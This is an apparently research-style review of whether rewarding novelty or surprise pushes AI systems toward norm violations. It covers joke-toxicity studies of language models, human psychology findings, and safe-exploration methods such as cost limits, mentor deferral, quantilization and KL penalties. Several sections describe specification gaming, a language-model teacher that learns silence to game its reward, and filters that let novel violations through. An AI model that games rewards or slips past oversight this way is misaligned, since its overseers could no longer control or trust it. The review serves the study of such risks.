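The two raters' toxicity rates differed widely. The specialised classifier labelled 71% of the jokes written without personas as toxic, while the language model rater labelled 35% of the same jokes toxic. Mistral Small had the highest toxicity rate according to the classifier and the lowest according to the language model rater, and the reverse was true of OLMo 2 13B.

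A bigger problem is that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled more than 80% of the serious headlines toxic before anyone had turned them into satire. News is full of wars and crimes, so the model may have been reacting to grim subjects rather than to insults or hatred. If the rater of the jokes had the same weakness, some of the jokes it labelled toxic would be about death and break no norm. Black humour of that kind could well be both surprising and funny.

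All the set-ups came from jokes that originally had a stereotypical punchline, which Dogra and colleagues intended as an opportunity for the models to go wrong. The stereotype rate of 55% to 58% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models use stereotypes when someone asks for a joke. The filter removed stereotypical set-ups but not toxic ones. The raters scored the whole joke, so a violent set-up could get it labelled toxic whatever the punchline.

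The paper describes a "bias amplification loop", in which models write harmful jokes and automated raters reward them. The experiment covers one pass through this loop, and no model learned from the ratings, so it measures what selection would favour but not drift. To measure drift, researchers could train a model for several rounds on the jokes the rater scored highest and a copy on randomly chosen jokes, then have people count the offensive jokes each one writes.

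### Asking for inoffensive jokes

Dogra and colleagues also told two of the models to complete the joke "without being offensive".

| Model and prompt | Stereotypical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, ordinary prompt | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B, inoffensive prompt | 51.6% | 46.3% |
| Ministral 8B, ordinary prompt | 60.9% | 27.1% |
| Ministral 8B, inoffensive prompt | 43.9% | 26.1% |

The instruction removed more than a quarter of Ministral's stereotypical jokes and about 15% of OLMo's, but it barely changed toxicity. OLMo's toxicity rate with the ordinary prompt was 44.2% in the main experiment, so its two baseline figures differ by more than the instruction's apparent effect.

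The researchers suggest that for many set-ups the models have no likely way to be funny without being toxic. That is possible, but the rater may instead be reacting to grim set-ups, and would then label the joke toxic whatever the punchline. Having people rate the punchlines separately would show which explanation is right.

### Making pictures "funnier"

A request for humour can also change which people appear in a picture. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni tested this in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025). According to PsyPost, research assistants had ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E draw pictures from 150 descriptions of human activities, then asked for a "funnier" version of each. Doing this twice gave 600 images.

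The funnier versions contained more stereotypical portrayals of old people, people with high body weight and people with poor eyesight. A neutral picture of someone reading might become a caricature of an old person in thick glasses. But racial minorities and women appeared less often. Saumure suggests that developers have done most to correct bias against politically sensitive groups. The change seemed to come mainly from the image generator rather than ChatGPT's descriptions.

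If Saumure is right, the violations that appear when a model is asked for humour depend on which ones developers have already suppressed. The study didn't measure surprisal, though, and thick glasses on an elderly reader are a visual cliché. The study is therefore evidence that asking for humour can increase stereotypes, but not that asking for the unexpected does.

Text models don't seem to neglect the same groups. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes in which a member of one group mocked a member of another, then swapped the groups. Four models refused 21 to 44 percentage points more often when a skinny person mocked a fat person than when the roles were reversed. Their gaps were larger for jokes between able-bodied and physically disabled people. The fifth, Grok 4, showed no gap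 for body weight and a 10-point gap for disability.

The models also judged a speaker's intentions differently when only the identities of the speaker and listener changed. Kim and colleagues treat this as unfair bias, but many people also consider the teller's identity when they decide whether a joke is acceptable. Dogra and colleagues' raters saw only the text of each joke, so they couldn't take the teller or the audience into account.

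## Studies of people and of what they share

Language models are trained on human writing, so their surprisal depends on what people write about as well as on what people do. Murder is rare in life but common in news reports and crime novels, while hardly anyone writes about dropping a receipt on the pavement. People's own sense of what is usual is also biased, because it depends partly on what they approve of.

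### What people call normal

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe tested whether people use "normal" simply to mean "average". They asked 92 people online about 20 topics. Roughly a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount. The table shows the mean answers for five of the topics.

| | Guessed average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
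| Lies told in a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Middle-school students bullied | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |
| Money cheated on taxes | 605 | 136 | 637 |

For 14 of the 20 topics, the amount people called normal lay between the guessed average and the ideal. Tax cheating was one of the exceptions, with a normal amount slightly above the guessed average. Across all topics, the guessed average had about twice the weight of the ideal in predicting the normal amount.

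A later experiment tested whether the ideal changes people's sense of the normal. Bear and Knobe showed 302 people 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool for one second each, each with a grade for how well the tool worked. They varied which lengths were common and which length earned the best grades. Participants who then produced a "normal" tool shifted its length toward both the average (a coefficient of 0.23) and the ideal (0.32), although the two together explained only 15% of the variation. Those who produced an "average" tool did not shift toward the ideal, so the first group had not just misremembered the average.

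In the exam example, participants guessed that about 35% of students cheat but considered 16% a normal rate. If a study measures surprise by asking people, raters who think this way will mark a common violation as more abnormal than its frequency justifies, and the enrichment ratio will be too high.

### Immoral acts that seem impossible

Disapproval can also make an act seem impossible. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) describes experiments that Phillips ran with Fiery Cushman, in which participants judged whether various solutions to a person's practical problem were possible. In one story, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The solutions included hailing a taxi, fixing the car by banging on it, teleporting, sneaking onto public transport and selling the car for a ride.

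There were 144 such events. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge each one, and the other half could take as long as they liked. People who had time to reflect rarely called immoral or irrational solutions impossible, while those in a hurry did so almost 40% of the time. Time pressure made no real difference to how people judged ordinary solutions such as the taxi.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the result in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* replicated it again with 192 people and 240 actions. The paper also cites earlier work in which children aged three to five judged that stealing was impossible and would require magic.

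The same paper comes close to measuring whether people expect wrong acts to be rare. A separate group of 240 people rated how improbable, immoral or irrational each action was. In one story, Emily bakes a cake for her son's class and then discovers that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. The immoral actions included lying that the cake is nut-free, and the improbable ones included discovering a nut-free cake in the house. On average, people rated the immoral actions almost as improbable as the actions designed to be improbable. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance, whereas the improbable actions differed from ordinary ones by 4.59.

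So people seem to find flagrant wrongdoing surprising. But the researchers wrote these actions to be clearly immoral, and participants might have rated white lies and small evasions as much more probable. Participants rated irrational actions, such as postponing the party for a month, and physically impossible ones, such as zapping the nuts from the cake, as even less probable than the immoral ones. Keeping only the most improbable actions on the list would probably leave more absurd actions than immoral ones.

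Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, argue that the actions people consider by default are both likely and valuable. Phillips sees this as a useful shortcut, because immoral and irrational actions are seldom good solutions. It also gives a reason to expect a higher share of norm-violating outputs when a novelty objective rewards a system for ideas that people would not have thought of. Such a system will search among the options that people screened out, some of them because they are wrong. The share that are wrong depends on how many of the others are merely silly or impractical.

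Time pressure also distorts judgments of right and wrong. Another 584 people each judged the same 240 actions by one of five moral standards, such as whether an action was acceptable or should be allowed. When they had to answer within 1.55 seconds, they were more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions were not permissible. The change was clearest for improbable actions, such as finding a nut-free cake, which wrongs nobody. Judgments of immoral actions didn't change, so the hurried participants weren't just answering "no" to everything.

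Many studies of AI outputs rely on paid raters, who have an incentive to work fast. If they behave like these participants, they will mark some strange but harmless outputs as unacceptable. Researchers could check for this by giving the same outputs to a second group of raters who have more time.

### Statements that clash with a reader's values

Whether a norm violation surprises someone also depends on that person's norms. In *Right or Wrong?* (2009), Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 43 Dutch men as they read statements one word at a time. Twenty-one belonged to a strict Christian party, which only men could join at the time, and 22 were non-religious and voted for parties with opposing views. Each man saw one version of each statement, such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable/unacceptable course of action".

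The brain's response changed within a quarter of a second of the first word that revealed a clash with the reader's values. The researchers found three differences between clashing and agreeable words, each of about half a millionth of a volt:

| Time after the word appeared | Effect size (partial eta squared) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 200–250 milliseconds | 0.16 | Unexpected, possibly the start of the emotional response |
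| 375–425 milliseconds | 0.11 | More effort to make sense of the word |
| 500–650 milliseconds | 0.18 | Extra attention to something unpleasant |

The middle response, called the N400, is the most relevant to surprise. It also grows when a word doesn't fit its context, as in "He took his coffee with cream and dog." The two groups showed the same pattern for opposite versions of the statements. When the word came before the issue ("I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia"), responses to agreeable and clashing words did not reliably differ.

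Van Berkum and colleagues offer several explanations for the N400 result. Readers may expect words that match their values, an objectionable word may attract more analysis because it matters to them, or approval and disapproval may be part of a word's meaning. Only the first explanation involves surprise in the ordinary sense. The main analysis excluded about a third of the answers because they were mild, missing or contrary to the view of the reader's group. When the researchers put the mild answers back, the N400 effect shrank from 0.50 to 0.32 microvolts.

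The men in both groups had presumably met the opposing view many times, so their response does not prove that the view is rare. A language model trained on the writing of both groups might easily predict either version of the sentence. Researchers who measure readers' surprise therefore have to say which readers they mean, and they should not rely on those readers alone to judge which statements are objectionable.

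### Good things are more alike

The arguments so far concern how often violations occur, but novelty search measures distance, so it matters how much bad things differ from one another. *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity* (Alves, 2016) reviews evidence that they differ more than good things do. In a first study, Unkelbach and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 40 positive and negative words. The positive words clustered more closely than the negative ones.

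Alves, Alex Koch, Christian Unkelbach and Tobias Krüger then repeated the test with other material. In some studies, participants thought of their own positive and negative words. In another, they listed good and bad events from their lives on seven consecutive days. They arranged the items on a computer screen with similar ones close together. In all six studies that used this method, the positive items were closer together than the negative ones. Similarity scores calculated from existing ratings gave the same result for about 1,000 photographs and for the positive and negative words in a database of around 14,000.

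Similarity judgments might reflect people's feelings about the items, so the researchers also counted how often the original 40 words appeared together on web pages and in passages from 738 books. Positive words appeared together more often. These counts correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.56 for the web and 0.73 for the books. Alves concedes that this pattern could also have a subjective origin, since people wrote the pages and books. That makes little difference for a language model, which learns from the text whatever caused the pattern.

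The proposed explanation is that good qualities tend to lie in the middle of a scale, with a different way to go wrong at each end. For example, an attractive face has features close to the average, while an unattractive one can differ from it in many ways. This resembles the "more ways to be bad" argument but adds data on how much the bad things differ from one another.

An invented example shows how the spread would affect novelty scores. Suppose three good items lie at 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and four bad ones lie at 1, 3, 7 and 9. If the novelty score is the average distance to the two nearest neighbours, the good item at 5.0 scores 0.2, while the bad ones at 1 and 9 score 2.9. A program that bred from the highest scorers would start with the bad items.

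Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017), in *Why good is more alike than bad*, use this difference in similarity to explain why negative information affects people more strongly. Koch told Chicago Booth that people pay more attention to negative information "because the novelty value is higher". For example, people whose trips to the dentist are usually uneventful won't dwell on them.

This is some of the best evidence for enrichment under distance-based measures, but I have two reservations. First, "negative" in these studies means unpleasant, and unpleasant things such as an illness or a cockroach need not violate a norm. Second, the variety is across negative things as a whole, and a single kind of violation can be very uniform, as phishing emails are.

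### False news and findings that don't replicate

People also select for novelty when they decide what to share or publish, and they leave records that researchers can check. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced how stories that fact-checkers had classed as true or false spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The data covered about 126,000 cascades of retweets involving around 3 million people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

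To measure novelty, the researchers compared the stories with what a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days. False stories were more novel, and people more often expressed surprise and disgust when they replied to them. This fits the idea that a preference for novelty helps falsehoods spread but doesn't prove it, since false stories may differ from true ones in other ways that attract retweets. Fact-checkers also look at stories that somebody already doubts rather than a random sample of news, so we can't use the data to estimate how common falsehood is among all novel stories.

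*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports a similar pattern in replications of 100 published psychology studies. Of the original results, 97% were statistically significant, compared with 36% of the replications. More surprising original findings were less likely to replicate, but the correlation was about −0.24, so surprise accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

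Even honest and careful researchers would produce this pattern. Suppose they test 100 expected hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and 100 surprising ones, of which 10 are true. Their tests detect 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. The expected hypotheses then yield 40 true positives and 2.5 false positives, so about 94% of the positive results are correct. The surprising ones yield 8 true positives and 4.5 false positives, so only 64% are correct. A journal that preferred surprising results would therefore publish more errors.

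This example also shows why neither study can substitute for a study of moral norms. When well-informed people find a claim improbable, we have a reason to think it false, because their expectations are estimates of what is true. That an act is improbable is not a comparable reason to think it wrong, since giving a kidney to a stranger is rare too. The two studies therefore support the thesis for norms of accuracy, at least where people select mainly for novelty, but leave open whether it holds for norms against cruelty, theft and insult.

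### Are creative people less ethical?

If seeking the unexpected encourages wrongdoing, creative people might behave worse than others. *Creativity and unethicality* (2021), a meta-analysis by Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, covered 36 studies with 6,783 participants and found a weak positive association between creativity and unethical behaviour, according to Kara-Yakoubian's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* (2022). The association appeared only in studies that used objective measures of unethical behaviour, such as tests, and not in those that asked people about their own conduct. Storme and colleagues trusted the objective measures more because people tend to hide their misdeeds.

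Some studies found a link between creativity and unethical behaviour and others didn't, which is a reason for caution. Meta-analysts who looked at ethical behaviour have even found that it goes together with creativity.

Some of the literature also has data problems. Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely reported in 2012, from five experiments, that creative people cheated more and that putting people in a creative frame of mind increased cheating. Reis, Pfister and colleagues note in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (2023) that a journal retracted a later study that seemed to support the link, because its results were fraudulent. The meta-analysis by Storme and colleagues came out before that retraction, so its estimate needs recalculating if it included the study. Gino and Ariely also co-wrote a separate paper on honesty pledges, which its journal retracted in 2021 after other researchers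 found evidence of fabricated data in one experiment. The 2021 retraction doesn't show anything wrong with their creativity experiments, but it would be unwise to rely on them without independent replication.

Reis and colleagues ran a preregistered test of this kind with a different method. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks for about ten minutes. One group thought of unusual uses for a pen and a bottle, another looked for a word that linked three others (such as "gold" for "fish", "mine" and "rush"), and a control group sorted labels by a fixed rule. Before and after the task, everyone thought of a number from 1 to 8 and said whether it matched a number on the screen. A match earned 50 pence, and nobody could check the answer.

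Honest participants would report a match 12.5% of the time. The published model implies that about 27% reported one before the task and about 48% afterwards, which would mean that the share of liars rose from roughly 16% to 41%. But the rise was similar in all three groups, and participants who scored higher on a separate test of verbal creativity were no more likely to report a match. Without the control group, the researchers might have concluded that ten minutes of creative thinking more than doubled the rate of lying.

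The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the estimated difference between the creative groups and the control group was imprecise. Reis and colleagues also chose to test a lie that takes no imagination, to separate willingness to cheat from skill at inventing ways to do it. Creative people may be better at devising ways to cheat even if they are no more willing to cheat than anyone else.

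### Violations that nobody finds surprising

Many violations are too common to be surprising. On British roads with a 30 mph limit, government traffic counters regularly find more than 40% of cars exceeding the limit in free-flowing traffic. If the share is 45%, seeing a car speed has a surprisal of 1.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. The enrichment ratio for speeding then can't exceed 2.2, even if every surprising car is speeding.

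A reward for unusual speeds would favor cars going 80 mph or 8 mph over one going 34. If half of the favored cars were extreme speeders and half were crawling, the violation rate would be 50%, barely above the 45% for all cars, but the average violation would be far more dangerous. For common violations like speeding, a test of drift that only counts violations would miss most of the harm, so researchers would also need to record how serious each one was.

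Stereotyping is common for a different reason. A belief about a group becomes a stereotype only once many people share it. A model trained on thousands of stories in which the nurse is a woman and the engineer is a man will predict such stories easily, so a reward for surprisal would favour the male nurse and the female engineer. It might also favour a new insult, and the balance between the two depends on what else the designer rewards.

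## Proposed constraints and how well they work

The simplest way to constrain a curious agent is to subtract from its reward when it does harm. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) tried this on a robot hand that could damage itself and the things it touched.

### A penalty beside the curiosity bonus

The hand's total reward at time $t$ was

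$$r'_t = r_t + r^f_t + r^s_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the task, $r^f_t$ is a negative reward for impacts, and $r^s_t$ is a bonus for surprise. An impact is a sudden increase in the force on a fingertip. The penalty rose steeply with its size, so that an increase of 1 newton cost about 0.12 points and an increase of 5 newtons cost about 5.

In simulation, a hand with no task and only a surprise bonus had a maximum impact of 5 to 15 newtons per attempt. The penalty reduced this to 0 to 5 newtons. These figures exclude attempts in which the hand touched nothing, so they show that contact became gentler but not whether the hand still explored as much.

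Huang and colleagues then rewarded the hand for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force. With the penalty and no surprise bonus, the hand learned to avoid touching anything, because it was penalized before it ever earned the reward. Similarly, Mantiuk and colleagues' agent, which was rewarded for empowerment, stayed alive by never leaving its starting area.

A bonus for surprising movements didn't solve the problem, because the hand explored unusual finger positions and rarely touched the block. With a bonus for wrong predictions about the penalty itself, the hand learned to press the block as quickly as one trained without any penalty, and much more gently. It also learned to press a fragile block that broke at impacts above 3 newtons. Results on a real robot hand were similar, with three training runs for each reward.

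For the impact penalty to work, the researchers had to fade out the surprise bonus for hard impacts. Otherwise, the bonus for an impact that was difficult to predict could have offset the penalty. Any fixed penalty has this weakness, because a sufficiently novel violation can earn a bonus larger than the penalty.

One remedy is to cap the bonus, as *CDE* does. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the bonus can add at most 0.5, a penalty above 0.5 always outweighs the bonus for a novel violation. But a violation that also raises the ordinary reward may still increase the total score. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, avoids fixed penalties for this reason.

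### A limit on total cost

A designer can instead set a limit $d$ on the expected total cost of a run and have the agent maximise its reward within that limit. The usual training method adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it whenever the average cost exceeds $d$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee that any particular run is safe. If each violation costs 1 and $d$ is 0.01, an agent can commit one violation in every hundred runs and still meet the limit. It may also exceed the limit many times during training.

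As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, designed an agent to stay within the limit during learning as well. In its exploration phase, its only goal is to visit states that it can't yet predict:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal{Q}} J_c(\pi,f')\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty about what will follow action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of models of the world that fit its data, and $J_c$ is the expected total cost. The agent is optimistic about how much it will learn and pessimistic about the cost. If ten plausible models predict that a manoeuvre is harmless and an eleventh predicts a cost above the limit, the agent doesn't try it.

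The researchers tested the method on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It incurred no costs over ten episodes. An explorer without the constraint broke the limits, as did a version that ignored uncertainty about costs. In the pendulum task, the constrained and unconstrained explorers both covered the possible states well, which is good evidence that an agent can seek novelty without crossing a known boundary. However, the constrained explorer earned a lower final reward.

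The guarantee needs at least one policy that is known to be safe at the start. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first gave the agent 200,000 steps of practice in which safety didn't count. After that, it broke the limits much less often than the agents they compared it with, but it still broke them sometimes.

A cautious backup policy can fill the same role. In Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, an agent with a curiosity bonus acts freely as long as

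$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far and $\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then handing control to the backup. When the sum reaches $d$, the backup takes over. Wendl and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected cost within the limit with high probability, if the world is smooth enough and the backup is safe. In five training runs with a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, the agent ended up earning roughly twice the backup's reward and stayed within the limit throughout.

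A sensor can measure all of these costs, but nobody has a comparable cost function for insults or deceit. Hard-coding prohibitions works for dangers the designer foresees. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could prohibit every possible failure of an agent in a complex environment in advance, and a search for novelty is likely to turn up the cases nobody foresaw.

### Rewarding what people find interesting

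Novelty measures also reward trivial differences. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that could spend forever arranging silverware in slightly new patterns. The paper proposes using a language model to identify tasks a person would find interesting, on the grounds that the model was trained on a great deal of human writing about interesting and boring things.

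The program first gives each task a weight according to the agent's learning progress on it. The language model then sees which tasks the agent already does well and labels the others as interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weights of the boring ones by 0.001.

The researchers ran one test in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were far too hard. If the agent made equal progress on the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, perfect labels of which tasks were interesting would raise the share of training spent on those tasks from 14% to 99%. Agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

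A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code. It then compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive to check whether the new one is interesting, which can mean novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile.

The Crafter test shows that a language model can recognise pointless repetition, but it provides little evidence about norm violations, because Zhang and colleagues removed the game's enemies and the need to find food, and none of the remaining tasks was immoral. People are also interested in many things they disapprove of, such as murders and scandals, and false stories on Twitter were more likely to be shared than true ones. A model that accurately predicts human interest could favour the same things, unless it interprets "worthwhile" as excluding them.

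Removing boring tasks can even raise the share of violations, for the same reason that a coherence filter can. Suppose the judge rates 100 of 1,000 tasks as interesting, including all 5 that involve harm. Discarding the other 900 raises the harmful share from 0.5% to 5%.

### Deferring to a mentor

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by letting someone else decide what to try. Cohen and colleagues proposed such an agent, Mentee, in the same paper that proved an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Mentee never explores on its own. It usually takes the action it expects to earn the most reward, but when it has a lot to learn, it lets a mentor choose its actions and observes the results.

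The difficult part is deciding when to defer. Mentee does so with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where $V_{m,k}$ is the amount of information that, $k$ steps ago, it expected to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The fractions add up to 1, so $\beta$ is a weighted average over spans of every length. Including estimates from earlier steps makes it more likely that the mentor stays in control for a whole span. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily the agent defers.

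Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for agents that give little weight to the very distant future. First, the probability that the agent defers to its mentor goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn, which is also why BayesExp and Inq explore less over time. Second, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, because it learns to predict the results of the mentor's behaviour and would switch to copying the mentor if that brought more reward.

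The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave 1 point three times in four, while an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step forever after. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

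A human mentor would have to make 67,000 decisions in a million steps, which is a lot of work. The safety guarantee also covers only exploration. If Mentee's model of the world wrongly predicts that an untried action will yield high reward, Mentee will take that action without asking the mentor. It will also steal without asking if the model correctly predicts that theft yields high reward, because the mentor's honesty affects what the agent observes but doesn't rule out any action.

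Mentee tries new things for their own sake only when its mentor does, which is its main drawback for a designer who wants novelty. Cohen and colleagues think a mentor who can spot danger as it arises should simply veto risky actions, which interferes less. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed that sequence.

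### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Quantilization limits how hard a system optimises. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The system starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by some score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that distribution's expected harm.

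Suppose the score is novelty, $q$ is 0.1, and 1% of the trusted outputs break a norm. Of 1,000 outputs, 10 are violations, and the system picks from the 100 most novel. In the worst case, all 10 violations are among those 100, and the violation rate is 10%. If violations are no more novel than other outputs, the rate stays at 1%. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% at this $q$, a designer needs a trusted distribution with at most 0.1% violations.

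The guarantee is unusually useful here because it doesn't depend on how the score works or on whether anyone can recognise a violation. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows, however, that it does depend on the kind of error in the score. The guarantee holds when the score leaves out harms, because the score can then underestimate an action only by a limited amount. If the score can also underestimate actions without limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and imitating the trusted behaviour is safer.

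Carey used recordings of people playing to test quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, the agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilizers did better than the ordinary agents in all three games. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation of the players in the leaning game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory guaranteed their performance only in the pinball game. A shortage of data was probably one difficulty, since the top 10% of 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

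The protection also weakens with repetition. If a system picks from the top 10% ($q = 0.1$) at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it's unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, and that designers may be tempted to keep lowering $q$ because doing so seems to improve performance, though the system may then fail suddenly.

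Quantilization also limits novelty, because it can't produce anything the trusted distribution never would. A system that picks the most original 10% of a careful writer's jokes will produce good jokes by that writer, but not a new kind of humour.

### Penalties for straying from a trusted model

Developers of language models commonly use a softer version of the same idea. They subtract a penalty proportional to the relative entropy (also called KL divergence) between the model in training, $\pi$, and the model it started from, $\pi_0$. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy for a reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

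$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

An answer that was impossible under $\pi_0$ stays impossible, and an unlikely one needs a high reward to become common.

This formula shows what happens when the reward includes surprise. Suppose $R(y)$ is a quality score $r(y)$ plus $\lambda$ times the answer's surprisal under $\pi_0$, measured with natural logarithms. Then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1-\lambda/\beta}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

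Apart from the quality term, this is the temperature formula applied to whole answers. Setting $\lambda$ to half of $\beta$ has the same effect as raising the temperature to 2, which made the harmful opening about seven times as common in the earlier invented example. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, the rarest answers become the most likely, unless the quality term prevents it. So the penalty restrains a reward for surprise only if it is stronger than the reward.

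Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the starting model only imitates the people a designer trusts. Suppose those people never do a certain thing, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule it out. A new model that copies the imitation exactly incurs no penalty, even though it does the thing 1% of the time and its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

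Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter ones. After an unprecedented event, it must still give some weight to the possibility that people would now behave in a new but simple way. "Behave as before until event $E$, then maximise the reward" is a short program. If it needs 20 more bits than "behave as before", the imitator gives it at least about a millionth as much weight. An agent can therefore switch to maximising reward after $E$ and incur a one-off penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because there will always be some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

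The penalty is weakest in the situations that a novelty objective rewards. An agent with a novelty bonus therefore has a reason to seek them out, while an ordinary agent has to wait for them to occur.

To see whether real systems behave this way, the researchers trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. They rewarded it more when the student's replies were more positive, and they set a fixed limit on the total divergence instead of using the usual penalty. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point.

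With a limit of 10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the agent used most of the limit to switch to silence early in the conversation. This limit is equivalent to quantilizing with a $q$ of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps responding with silence. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the original model's to this agent's 85% of the time.

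The experiment supports the claim that an agent can move far from human behaviour with little penalty, as long as the new behaviour is simple. It doesn't show drift under a novelty objective, because the reward was for positive replies, silence is at worst rude, and GPT-3.5 usually rated the original model's conversations as more complex or unpredictable.

One proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted people it imitates. If three models put the probability of an action at 20%, 10% and zero, the imitator uses zero. When this leaves too few options, the system asks a person for help. A system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted people, if an accurate model of them is among the plausible ones. However, nobody yet knows how to build a practical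 version.

There seems to be no direct reply to the argument, and related work has found other weaknesses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty doesn't help if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. For example, suppose an answer with a probability of one in a million wrongly earns a billion points. Raising its probability to one in a thousand increases the KL divergence by only about 0.006 nats but adds about a million points to the expected reward.

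*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a very strong penalty acts uniformly on all deviations, so it would hold back a harmless new idea as much as a harmful one.

### Where learned filters fail

A program can check exactly whether a game map meets a minimal criterion, but designers have to rely on a model's judgment to detect cruelty or deceit. Telling the generating model to be inoffensive has limited effect, as the joke experiment showed. The alternative is a separate filter trained on labelled examples. Such a filter is likely to make most of its mistakes on outputs unlike those examples, and a novelty objective selects such outputs.

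To see how much this could matter, suppose that 5% of a system's familiar outputs and 5% of its unfamiliar outputs are violations, and that the filter never blocks an acceptable output.

| | Familiar outputs | Unfamiliar outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 8,550 | 950 |
| Violations | 450 | 50 |
| Violations the filter misses | 9 (2%) | 20 (40%) |
| Violation rate after filtering | 0.1% | 2.1% |

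The filter catches 94% of all violations, which would look good in a test on random outputs. But violations make up 0.3% of all outputs that pass and 2.1% of the unfamiliar ones that pass. Filtering therefore raises the enrichment ratio from 1, meaning no enrichment, to about 7.

In an evolutionary search, violations that the filter misses could become more common over time, because only they can become parents of the next generation. If their offspring resemble them, the filter will tend to miss those too. The search would then drift toward violations even if new ones arose no more often than before.

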